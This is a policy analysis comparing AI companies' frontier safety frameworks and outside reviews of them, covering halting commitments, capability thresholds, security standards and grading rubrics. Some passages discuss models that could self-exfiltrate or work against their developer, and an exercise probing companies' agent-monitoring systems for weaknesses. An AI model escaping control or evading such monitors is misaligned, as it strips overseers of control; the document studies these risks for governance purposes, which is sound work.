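METR summarised the halting element as commitments to stop deploying models and, "if necessary", to stop developing them. Anthropic had made that commitment almost word for word. OpenAI's ban on developing critical models also fits, though it allowed work that made a model safer. The company would resume improving the model's abilities only if "we can reasonably assure ourselves" that doing so was safe.

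Google DeepMind's rule does not fit METR's summary, because it let the company use "additional protocols" instead of pausing. The company could choose those protocols every time and never pause, so calling the rule a commitment to halt is misleading. Of METR's three summaries examined here, this one matters most, because pausing is the most demanding step a framework can require.

Google DeepMind's wording is defensible, because some early warnings would be false alarms, and it is sensible to respond to a false alarm by designing a better test. Anthropic's first policy also allowed staff to replace a test they considered too cautious.

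Anthropic would pause and then study the model, whereas Google DeepMind could continue training while its staff wrote a better test. If that took too long, the model could pass the real threshold without anyone knowing.

Anthropic later made its policy more flexible too. In the November 2024 edition, METR quotes a provision that lets Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures when the full ASL-3 safeguards are not ready. These measures, such as blocking a model's answers on a dangerous subject, must provide the same level of assurance but be faster or simpler to put in place. Withdrawing the model or deleting its weights would be a last resort that "should rarely be necessary". Anthropic still promised to pause the training of any equally capable model until the ASL-3 security was in place, so its rule remained stricter than Google DeepMind's original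 one.

By December 2025 the quoted passages fit METR's heading even less well. For Google DeepMind, METR quotes a list of conditions under which the company would consider a risk acceptable and continue, such as the model's security matching that of other models with similar capabilities. The passage contains no instruction to stop, so readers have to infer that the company would stop if it could not justify continuing. This is a weak basis for a stopping rule, particularly if "other models" includes those of careless competitors.

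OpenAI's rule on development had become blunter. The company must "halt further development" of a model at the critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet its standard for that level. On deployment, METR quotes a passage that gives OpenAI's leadership the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks".

### From three companies to twelve

The November 2024 edition kept the same three companies and eight elements. The main changes came from Anthropic's new policy, which had added a threshold for automated AI research and demoted self-copying from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. Self-copying was one of the four dangers that METR had described as common three months earlier, but it no longer had the same consequences at all three companies.

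In March 2025 METR expanded the comparison to twelve companies. It renamed "covered threat models" as "capability thresholds" and split halting into separate elements for deployment and development, bringing the total to nine elements. It also added a table showing which companies had each element. The December edition updated the table.

| Element | Companies with it, March 2025 | Companies with it, December 2025 |
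|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Updating | 12 | 12 |

"Common" had meant present in all three frameworks, but now meant present in most of them. In March, the only element that all twelve companies shared was a plan to update the document, which is also the easiest promise to keep. The rarest elements were halting development and full elicitation. These are among the more burdensome, because a commitment to halt development can stop a company's work, and full elicitation makes tests more likely to find something worrying.

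Splitting the halting element was an improvement because the old combined heading made differences between companies easy to miss. Amazon and Naver had conditions for stopping a release but none for stopping development, while the coding company Magic had the reverse.

Some of the twelve documents are not really the same kind of policy as the others. Cohere sells AI to businesses, and its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real harms, but a framework about them was unlikely to include a threshold for biological weapons, so its missing elements reflect its purpose more than Cohere's level of caution.

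The counts rose from 84 of a possible 108 to 89 between the two editions, but most of the gains seem to come from METR judging the same texts differently. Six entries changed from absent to present, and one from present to absent. Two of the six gains belong to xAI, which had replaced its draft with a finished framework. The other four belong to Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, and METR's index lists no updates to their documents.

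In Nvidia's entry for halting development, for example, the evidence is half a sentence about having "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Careful readers could disagree about whether that gives a condition for halting. Microsoft, which also has the element, wrote that if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause development and deployment until mitigation practices had improved enough to address the risk.

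xAI's entry under halting deployment is odder. The company set numerical limits for releasing a model, which are more precise than most of its competitors' conditions. One limit is that the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Another is that it must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, so a model that lied 49% of the time could meet it. Both limits count as conditions for halting in METR's sense.

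A table that marks all of these as "present" cannot separate strong frameworks from weak ones. In the December edition, six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. The median company has eight or nine. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), published the same month, gives companies' frameworks percentage scores. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 51%, almost triple the median, which puts the median at a little over 17%. The two results are compatible because most companies have written something under nearly every heading, but what they have written falls far short of a demanding standard.

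The December 2025 edition also set the companies' passages beside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law, Senate Bill 53. The two differ on halting development. Companies that sign the European code agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The passages METR quotes from the California law require a large developer to publish a framework and to describe, among other things, how it reviews its mitigations when deciding on a release. METR quotes nothing from the law in its section on halting development. It also warns that a gap between a company's framework and these rules does not necessarily mean the company is breaking them.

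The California law requires companies to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the choice of verb can have legal consequences that it did not have in 2024. A company that says it "will" test every three months could be in legal trouble if it misses a test, whereas one that "aims" to do so has an easy defence. Summaries that describe both as requirements hide this legal difference.

METR does not seem to have produced a 2026 edition. The December 2025 edition is the latest in METR's *Updates*, a list that runs to November 2026. That edition cites version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. METR's *Published company policies*, a newer copy of its index, lists version 3.1. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3.0, so the December 2025 edition's entry for Anthropic on halting development needs checking again.

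METR has meanwhile put more of its effort into examining what companies do. In 2026 it reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. METR says one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and found several new ones.

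## Written comparisons by policy analysts and researchers

METR described the frameworks without judging whether they were good enough. Other reviewers did judge this in 2024, in prose and without scores. They disagreed most specifically about whether OpenAI had set its thresholds too high, and comparing the texts settles part of that disagreement.

### Nine criteria

In early 2024, Jack Titus, a policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote one of the first comparisons, *Scaling AI Safely: Can Preparedness Frameworks Pull Their Weight?* It was the Federation's reply to a request from NIST, the US standards agency, for advice on the risks of generative AI. Google DeepMind had not yet published a framework, so Titus compared version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP with the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

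He adapted his nine criteria from METR's 2023 post and the two frameworks. He thought no existing framework met most of them, even though criteria borrowed from the documents under review should be fairly easy to meet. The table summarizes his findings.

| Criterion | Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | OpenAI, beta version |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the full range of catastrophic risks | Misuse and autonomy; nothing on persuasion | Four categories, including persuasion, plus a search for unknown risks |
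| State an acceptable level of risk | No | No |
| Define thresholds clearly, with numbers if possible | Too vague | Too vague |
| Give detailed test procedures | Detailed for autonomy, vague for misuse | Only a mock scorecard |
| Commit in advance to mitigations for each threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Choose mitigations that work | Too weak against states | Too late for a model that can escape |
| Back the commitments with governance | Good, apart from the emergency clause | Good |
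| Update the framework regularly | Yes | Yes |
| Publish most results and methods | Promised, where possible | No promise to publish scorecards |

Anthropic could list the tasks and the conditions for success in its autonomy tests because it had developed them with METR, which specialises in such tests. For misuse, it was still working out with outside experts what to test. OpenAI's mock scorecard contained made-up results for all four risk categories, but Titus did not think it amounted to a full set of procedures.

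Anthropic promised to publish its test results after releasing a model, where possible and sometimes with a delay. OpenAI made no such promise about its scorecards, although Titus noted that it had since published research on whether its models help people create biological threats. That was to OpenAI's credit, but the company published the research voluntarily and could stop doing so.

Neither company had stated its risk tolerance. Titus wanted each to state, in numbers, the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept, so that outsiders could judge the rest of its framework against that level. He acknowledged that nobody had a scientific way to measure catastrophic risk from AI, but thought the leading developers would have to start work on one.

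He was a little unfair to Anthropic about its emergency clause. He worried that Anthropic could set aside its commitments whenever it judged that another developer was scaling recklessly, but he left out Anthropic's promise to act only in consultation with governments and to make its case publicly as far as possible.

### Escape and theft

Titus objected most strongly to how OpenAI handled models that can copy themselves out of the company's systems. OpenAI (2023) graded a model critical for autonomy if, among other things, it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security". The company then had to use mitigations to bring the grade down to high. Filters, access limits and monitoring only work while the company controls the model, and Titus pointed out that a model at this level could by definition escape that control, making those mitigations useless. He thought OpenAI should not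 train or even possess a model that came close to this level.

OpenAI has a partial defence, because its definition of critical depends on the company's security as well as on the model. Better security could move a model back below the critical threshold, and OpenAI had promised to harden its security by the time any model reached high, the grade below critical. If the hardening worked, no model would become critical in this way, so the clause would matter mainly if the hardening failed. Starting to design mitigations at that point would be risky.

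OpenAI also required dependable evidence that a critical model would not begin critical-level tasks without instructions. A model that could escape but reliably would not is less alarming, but it is hard to see what evidence could have shown this. Anthropic had written that it was generally not yet possible to provide affirmative evidence that a model was safe.

Titus's strongest objection to Anthropic was that ASL-3 security would make theft by states expensive but not unlikely. He reasoned that states might well want a model that could help cause a catastrophe, so a more cautious company would make theft by anyone unlikely.

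Anthropic had expected AI to help non-state attackers first, and planned to deal with states at higher safety levels. In version 2.0, it excluded states that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups with similar resources, from the scope of ASL-3 security because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

This is plausible for biological weapons, since a state with its own weapons programme gains little from help that would mainly benefit an undergraduate. But a state could pass the weights on, or lose them to someone who would benefit more. A model that speeds up AI research would be useful to almost any state, and Anthropic seems to have agreed, since it expected to need to protect such models from states.

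Titus did not want governments to leave AI risks to companies, even with better safeguards. He compared AI to climate change, where no single company's emissions cause the sea to rise. A framework covers one developer's models, so it is poorly suited to harms that build up from many developers. He also worried that impressive frameworks would make regulation seem less urgent, though California has since regulated AI.

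Titus thought the frameworks did more good than harm. He thought some of the promises, such as Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause, demanded enough of the companies to show that they were serious. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment.

### SaferAI's feedback to OpenAI

SaferAI, which later gave the frameworks numerical ratings, sent OpenAI written feedback in early 2024. SaferAI's *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* lists "remarkable improvements" over Anthropic's RSP, then makes ten suggestions. SaferAI preferred OpenAI's framework on testing frequency, governance and the search for unknown risks, but drew on Anthropic's for three of its suggestions, including the one to publish test results.

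SaferAI preferred OpenAI's interval between tests, a doubling of effective compute, to Anthropic's, a fourfold increase. It cited research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It thought a dangerous ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less. Such an ability could emerge entirely between two of Anthropic's tests, while at least one of OpenAI's would fall within any threefold increase.

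SaferAI did not mention Anthropic's safety buffer, the gap between the warning level and the real threshold. The buffer helps with an ability that develops gradually, but much less with one that appears suddenly, because there may be nothing to detect at the warning level. SaferAI's preference for OpenAI's more frequent testing is therefore reasonable, provided that OpenAI could test that often.

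SaferAI also praised OpenAI's safety drills and the board's power to overrule the chief executive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed that power because it gave the board an option short of firing the chief executive, but wondered whether it would work in practice. OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group and could make decisions without it. SaferAI wanted some members from outside the company. In the review *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, forum writer Akash (2024) wanted to give people in safety roles a veto.

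Akash also found OpenAI's document much clearer than Anthropic's, which seemed written in a corporate style that gave policymakers the impression the situation was under control. Titus similarly preferred OpenAI's title, since "responsible scaling" presupposes that scaling will continue. Officials who read a more candid document are less likely to conclude that the companies have solved the problem, although candor does not make a company safer.

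SaferAI's first suggestion was to connect each capability threshold to an estimate of risk. In its example, an employee leaks a model and a terrorist uses it to create a new biological threat that kills 1% of the population. OpenAI could estimate the chance of each step from data, such as how often employees leak secrets at similar companies, and from structured surveys of experts. SaferAI thought that even a range as wide as 0.1% to 1% would help. For a scenario that kills 80 million people, that range gives 80,000 to 800,000 expected deaths, and few people would accept even the lower figure.

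SaferAI thought many of OpenAI's thresholds for "high" and "critical" risk were substantially too high. It objected to training a model with the security then in place if that model could help an undergraduate make a biological weapon. This objection overlooks OpenAI's promise to strengthen its security by the time it had such a model, but OpenAI had not committed to particular measures. SaferAI proposed a specific standard, that even a state spending billions should be unable to steal a model rated "high". Titus had asked Anthropic for much the same protection, and neither company had promised it.

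SaferAI's most original criticism was about mitigations during training. OpenAI's rule for further development depended on a model's grade with mitigations, but mitigations such as screening customers do not apply to a model still in training. If a model fails a test, the company could go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the training data and try again until it passes. This might produce a safer model, but it might also select one that does badly on the tests without being less capable, or one that sits just under the limit in every category. SaferAI suggested using forecasts to build in mitigations before the main training run, though it acknowledged that the science was not ready.

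### Two readings of all three frameworks

In November 2024, Stein-Perlman, who also scored whole companies on the website AI Lab Watch, summarised the three frameworks then available in a short reference post. Stein-Perlman judged all three inadequate but liked the basic idea behind them, because people who disagree about when danger will arrive may still agree on what to do when it does.

- **Anthropic:** the thresholds were imprecise and the safeguards abstract. ASL-4 would matter much more than ASL-3, and Anthropic had not yet defined it.
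- **OpenAI:** the thresholds were very high. The promised deployment mitigations were barely more specific than a promise to release a model only if it was safe.
- **Google DeepMind:** the company had not connected its safeguards to its capability levels, so the framework contained no real plan for responding to a dangerous model.

Stein-Perlman also noticed that OpenAI had written nothing directly about using a dangerous model inside the company. OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so its ban on deploying high-risk models did not cover use by its own staff. Anthropic's deployment standard did cover employees, but as people who might misuse the model, and it was not designed for a model that worked against the company. Google DeepMind acknowledged that guarding against such a model might need additional measures.

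Another gap was outside the frameworks. OpenAI seemed to be legally required to share its models with Microsoft, which had no obligation to follow the Preparedness Framework. The third-party audits that OpenAI had promised in December 2023 also did not seem to have happened. A reviewer who reads only the policy would miss these problems, which matter more than most differences in wording.

The second review, *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, appeared in December 2024 as a project for a course on AI governance. It described Anthropic's framework as the most concretely defined and Google DeepMind's as the vaguest on how to bring out a model's full abilities. Google DeepMind's framework also said little about when the company would halt development. The review's main criticism was that none of the three frameworks was a plan.

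One writer argued that a plan names the test, the date and the score that triggers a particular safeguard, and gives evidence that both the test and the safeguard work. The frameworks mostly omitted these details. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a released model was within the accepted range of risk. Anthropic did not specify the evidence or define the range, so the writer called this a "plan to make a plan".

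This assessment and Titus's, which called Anthropic's autonomy tests impressively detailed, differ because they covered different versions, and each was right about its own. Version 1.0 had an appendix of test tasks. Version 2.0 dropped predefined tests and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The new approach may well produce better testing, but it gives outsiders less to check unless Anthropic publishes its argument each time.

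The same writer objected to the phrase "acceptable levels" of risk because readers might assume it meant something like the standards for nuclear power, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%. The writer acknowledged that Amodei's figure covers AI from every developer, while the policy covers only Anthropic's own models. The figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a 10% risk from one of its models. The objection is still useful because Anthropic never said what level of risk it would accept.

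The article also overstated its case when it called Anthropic's footnote about reckless competitors a "get-out-of-RSP-free card" that amounted to ignoring the rest of the policy. The footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if the company added little to the overall risk, and required it to acknowledge that risk and press the US government to act. The writer credited Anthropic with openness and suspected that the other two companies would also lower their safeguards in that situation, though they had not said so. The deeper problem is that a cautious company is more likely to fall behind, and falling behind a reckless competitor would allow it to be less cautious.

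### Are OpenAI's thresholds too high?

Stein-Perlman (2023) welcomed OpenAI's framework in the post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* on the day it came out. A day later, Stein-Perlman added a warning that the high and critical thresholds were "way too high". Stein-Perlman wrote that a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching critical in any category, which would be a fatal flaw.

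When Stein-Perlman repeated in November 2024 that the thresholds were very high, a reader disagreed in the comments. The reader thought OpenAI's "high" thresholds for autonomy and cyberattacks were substantially lower than Anthropic's ASL-3 thresholds. To the reader, Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for autonomy seemed closer to OpenAI's "critical" threshold. The reader agreed that Anthropic had explained its thresholds more fully.

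The table compares the texts in force at the time, version 2.0 of the RSP and OpenAI's beta version.

| Ability | Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | OpenAI: high | OpenAI: critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Fully automates an entry-level remote researcher's job, or dramatically speeds up scaling | Carries out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks on a production codebase | Conducts AI research fully autonomously |
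| Self-copying | No trigger, only a checkpoint for more testing | No separate trigger | Survives and copies itself profitably with minimal instruction, or steals its own weights |
| Cyberattacks | No trigger, only continuing assessment | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carries out a detailed attack plan | Develops working exploits of all severity levels across all software, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
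| Biological and similar weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background | Helps anyone with basic training, or helps an expert develop a novel threat | Helps anyone create a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or automates the whole process |

The reader was right about AI research. OpenAI's high threshold comes first, because a model may be able to do some of the open-ended tasks in OpenAI's definition without being able to do a junior researcher's entire job. A model that can do the whole job can presumably do those tasks too, since they are the kind of work such a researcher does.

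Anthropic's alternative trigger was also demanding. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying yearly gains of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. A model would cross the threshold if it helped compress two years of that growth into one, which is roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

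The reader could have made the point more strongly. OpenAI could not release a model rated high until mitigations lowered its rating to medium. Anthropic's threshold for AI research required at least the ASL-3 security standard, but not the ASL-3 deployment standard, though Anthropic expected to need a strong argument that the model was not pursuing its own goals.

However, the reader's comparison left out Anthropic's earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached it. A model might well reach that checkpoint before OpenAI's high grade, so Anthropic could have tightened its security first, although this was only an aim, while OpenAI had made a commitment.

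The answer would have been less clear a year earlier, when early signs of self-copying still triggered Anthropic's ASL-3, while OpenAI's critical grade required a model that could survive in the outside world. Anthropic later decided that the abilities it had first described did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, and it had raised its threshold by the time of the argument in the comments. OpenAI had left its own unchanged.

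Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks but promised to keep studying the problem. OpenAI promised to act at a defined level, though that level was high. Its example of a high-value exploit was one that breaks into an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. A model that only let attackers work more than twice as fast would be graded medium, and OpenAI could release it.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons were nearly the same, and the small differences are hard to interpret. Anthropic's main text referred to helping people create or obtain weapons "and deploy" them, but its appendix used "obtaining, producing, or deploying", which is easier to meet. OpenAI required only help with creating a threat, so its threshold was lower than the one in Anthropic's main text and about the same as the one in the appendix.

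Stein-Perlman could still be right that OpenAI's thresholds were too high to be safe, even if they were lower than Anthropic's. Readers cannot determine this from the wording of the policies. They would need estimates of what a model just below each threshold could do, which SaferAI had asked OpenAI to produce.

The text supports one part of the worry. A model's overall grade was its highest grade in any category, so a model rated high in all four categories got the same overall grade as a model rated high in only one. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact, but had no rule for combining them. A model that was good at hacking, biology, persuasion and AI research could be much more dangerous than its grade suggested. OpenAI could not release such a model without mitigations, but could continue developing it and use it internally.

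OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman thought the new version had a more sensible structure and addressed the risks of misaligned models inside the company much better. The safeguards against those risks still seemed inadequate to Stein-Perlman, who also remained "moderately worried" about the thresholds.

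## GovAI's grading rubric

In September 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung published GovAI's rubric for grading frontier safety frameworks. Their sample table of grades covers five hypothetical frameworks, and they did not grade any real company, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote the rubric for governments, academics and civil society groups that wanted to judge the frameworks themselves, and hoped the grades would push companies to compete on safety.

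The rubric has seven criteria, two fewer than Titus used, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more specific.

### The seven criteria

The criteria fall into three categories. Effectiveness is about whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and adherence is about whether the company will follow it. Assurance is about whether outsiders can check either of these. A company can do well in one category and badly in another, for example by faithfully following a framework whose thresholds are far too high.

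The last two columns of the table give examples of evidence a grader could use. They are illustrations, not the rubric's 21 indicators.

| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader | Evidence in published text | Evidence inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework work if the company followed it? | Arguments for the thresholds and safeguards | Unpublished test results |
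| Effectiveness | Robustness | Would it still work if an assumption failed? | Safety buffers and backup measures | Results of drills |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Can the company do what it promises? | How demanding the promises are | Budgets and technical readiness |
| Adherence | Compliance | Will staff follow the rules? | Named roles and reporting channels | Incentives, such as bonuses tied to launch dates |
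| Adherence | Empowerment | Can the people in charge of safety do their jobs? | Their formal powers | Their resources and their autonomy in practice |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders tell what the company will do, and why? | Almost everything | Internal rules that fill in the gaps |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do independent outsiders check the company? | Promised reviews and published reports | What the reviewers saw, and how the company responded |

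Someone who has only the published framework can grade transparency with some confidence, because failing to find a rule after a careful reading is itself a reason to lower the grade. Credibility and robustness are harder to grade, but a reader can at least assess the company's arguments.

Public documents help least with grading adherence. OpenAI's beta framework, for example, let the company's leadership make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group. A reader can grade empowerment on that formal structure, but can't tell from the published text how often the leadership ignores the group's advice, whether the group has enough staff to check test results before a launch, or what happens to the career of someone who delays one.

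### From A to F

Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade depends on how far the framework meets the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

These tests can lead to different grades. No company knows how to measure catastrophic risk from AI precisely, so a framework could fall well short on credibility even though nobody can suggest an obvious improvement. A grader who gives most weight to how far the framework meets the criterion would grade it low, while one who looks for room for improvement might grade it higher.

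The test of effort against stakes also makes a grade depend on how dangerous the company's models are, not only on the framework's text. Having one outside expert read the framework once a year may be proportionate for a company whose models can do little harm, but not for one whose models could help someone build a biological weapon. The same framework could therefore deserve a lower grade a year later because the company's models had become more dangerous. The Leverhulme Centre's checklist, by contrast, gave a policy the same points for a practice however dangerous the company's models were.

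### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggested three ways to apply the rubric. The methods differ mainly in how much the graders can see and how much work the exercise takes.

| Method | How the graders work | What they normally see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Each expert grades the frameworks separately | Public documents | Lowest; mainly the experts' reading time |
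| Delphi study | Experts grade, see one another's anonymous grades and reasons, and may revise their own over several rounds | Public documents, plus what other experts noticed | Higher; the same people have to stay for every round |
| Audit | Independent auditors examine the company | Internal documents, staff and systems, if the company allows it | Highest; the company has to cooperate and protect confidential material |

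Even a survey takes a lot of work, because an expert who graded all twelve published frameworks would have to assign 84 grades. But a survey can show how much experts disagree, which the Leverhulme Centre's article did not report.

A Delphi study can correct simple mistakes, such as one expert missing a footnote that another has read, but it can't supply facts that none of the experts have. If nobody in the group knows the size of a company's safety budget, three rounds of discussion may only lead them to agree on a guess.

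Only an audit can properly test the adherence criteria, and only if the auditors get enough access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. By then, G42 and Anthropic had both committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Such a review could help someone grade adherence, but it would provide little evidence of effectiveness, because a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework.

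### An illustration: Google DeepMind's transparency

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is short enough to show how a grader might assess transparency. The grade here is illustrative; neither GovAI nor any other reviewer awarded it. A grader could reasonably ask whether the text is clear and complete and whether it gives reasons.

| Question | In favour of a higher grade | In favour of a lower grade |
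|---|---|---|
| Is it clear? | It defines effective compute and explains how early the warning tests should trigger | It says the company is "aiming to" test on schedule, and uses words such as "significantly" without a measure |
| Is it complete? | It lists unfinished work, including the missing link between thresholds and safeguards | It assigns no safeguards to any threshold, names no decision-maker and does not promise to publish test results |
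| Does it give reasons? | It explains why each of the seven thresholds matters | It does not explain why the company chose a sixfold interval, or present the research behind its four risk areas |

Google DeepMind's reasons for its thresholds are the best part, because a reader who disagrees with a threshold can see which claim to dispute. For example, one threshold concerns a model that can fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google DeepMind acknowledged that people with little expertise can already carry out such attacks, but explained that automation would make them much cheaper and possible at scale.

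The text gives much less detail about what would happen next. If a model became able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company would then "formulate a response plan", but a reader can't tell from the text which of its security and deployment levels would apply.

A grade of D seems about right. The framework partly meets the criterion but left much room for improvement, as the company's own list of future work shows. It explains the dangers carefully but includes very little on the response.

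A more generous grader could give Google DeepMind's framework a C for transparency. Google DeepMind was open about not having matched safeguards to thresholds, so readers would not be misled. On this view, the missing match is a serious flaw in the plan, but it should lower the grade for credibility instead.

A stricter grader could give it an E. In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that the text never uses the word "commit", and thought that only its promise of regular tests was precise enough for the company to commit to. If transparency means that outsiders can predict what a company will do, admitting that there is no plan yet doesn't help much. However, a grader who lowers both credibility and transparency for this reason counts one flaw in two of the seven grades.

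Graders could also interpret the same words differently. Stein-Perlman complained that the framework did not specify whether "deployment" includes use inside the company. The framework never defines the term, but one of its levels of deployment safeguards includes monitoring "large-scale internal deployments". One grader might consider the question mostly answered, while another might object that readers shouldn't have to infer an important definition from an example in a table.

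Stein-Perlman noted that Google DeepMind had published dangerous-capability tests and results for its recent releases, although its framework did not require this. Graders would probably give some credit for this if they were judging the company's openness, but none if they were judging only the framework. Anyone organising a survey would need to decide beforehand whether such voluntary practices count, so that the experts all grade the same thing.

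### Weights and judgment

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung acknowledged several limitations of their rubric. For example, it doesn't specify how much each criterion should count towards an overall grade.

Averaging the seven grades weights the categories unequally. Adherence has three criteria and the other two categories have two each, so adherence makes up 43% of the average and effectiveness only 29%. If an A is worth five points and an F none, a framework with an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for everything else averages 3.6, between a B and a C, although it would not keep risks acceptable even if the company followed it perfectly.

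Leaving out weights is defensible if graders publish all seven grades without combining them into an overall grade. The rubric's purpose was to allow nuanced comparisons and show where a framework could improve, and a single grade does neither well. Without weights, though, the rubric can't rank one framework above another unless it is at least as good on every criterion. Readers who want to know which company is best have to decide which criteria matter most.

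The rubric also relies heavily on the graders' judgment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the revised edition of SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues objected that a broad criterion such as robustness does not specify which practices would satisfy it. They used 65 narrower, weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each score, which makes it much easier for a company to find out why it lost points.

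Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that narrower criteria still require judgment, and their study assesses whether commitments are present rather than how good they are. A broad criterion at least lets a grader distinguish a serious safeguard from a token one. It also remains usable when frameworks change. A criterion that required tests at fixed increases in effective compute would have suited the 2023 frameworks, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind later tied more of their testing to releases. A grader using GovAI's rubric could consider whether the new approach was better without rewriting the criterion.

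Judgment becomes a bigger problem when graders publish only letter grades. In the Google DeepMind example, a C and an E might come from graders who agree on every fact and differ only on what transparency means. Unless the graders publish their reasons, readers can't distinguish this from a disagreement about how good the framework is.

### No known use on real frameworks

Nobody appears to have published grades for a real framework using GovAI's rubric. Stelling and colleagues also describe the rubric as a proposal that its creators did not apply. They say the same of Titus's nine criteria, which is less fair, because Titus did discuss how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks met them.

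One of the rubric's creators has since reviewed a framework without giving it grades. Schuett now goes by Jonas Freund, the name on his staff profile, GovAI's *Jonas Freund*. When Williams and Freund reviewed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in 2026, they wrote entirely in prose, though many of their points would fit under the rubric's headings:

- **Credibility:** dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks.
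- **Feasibility:** it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow.
- **Transparency:** Anthropic would publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including its reasons for continuing, and a list of safety goals.
- **External scrutiny:** Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. Independent review of the risk reports would happen only in narrow circumstances.

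Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive after studying the policy, largely because they valued the new reports and goals. Someone who cares more about effectiveness could accept all four points and still think the policy had become worse. Seven letter grades would have made it easier to see where such a reader disagreed with them, but would not have settled who was right.

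Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that scores high on their 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics like GovAI's, but nobody can check this without real grades to compare with their scores.

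## SaferAI's risk-management ratings

On 2 October 2024, SaferAI published risk-management ratings of six companies. Chow (2024) reported the results for TIME in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". SaferAI labelled OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and gave xAI a zero.

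SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said xAI got a zero, the lowest possible score, because it had published almost nothing about risk management. He hoped the company would publish something within six months, and it released a draft framework the following February. OpenAI similarly lost points in the Leverhulme review because it had not finished its framework.

TIME corrected its story the same day because it had said SaferAI tested the models itself. SaferAI had only assessed the companies' own red teaming and their plans for modelling and reducing risks.

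### Three dimensions

SaferAI based its criteria on how other dangerous industries manage risk, whereas Titus and METR had worked largely from the frameworks themselves. SaferAI complained that none of the three frameworks referred explicitly to the risk-management literature. It scored each company on three dimensions.

| Dimension | What SaferAI looked for |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | A systematic search for dangers, including red teaming that isn't limited to a list of known ones, and scenarios showing how each danger could lead to harm |
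| Risk tolerance and analysis | A stated level of acceptable risk, thresholds and safeguard targets that follow from it, and tests that would catch a model crossing a threshold |
| Risk mitigation | Concrete plans for safeguards, and evidence that they would be good enough |

A score of 0 meant a company had virtually no risk management, and anything above 4 counted as strong. Anthropic's score was the highest, but it was below the midpoint of the scale.

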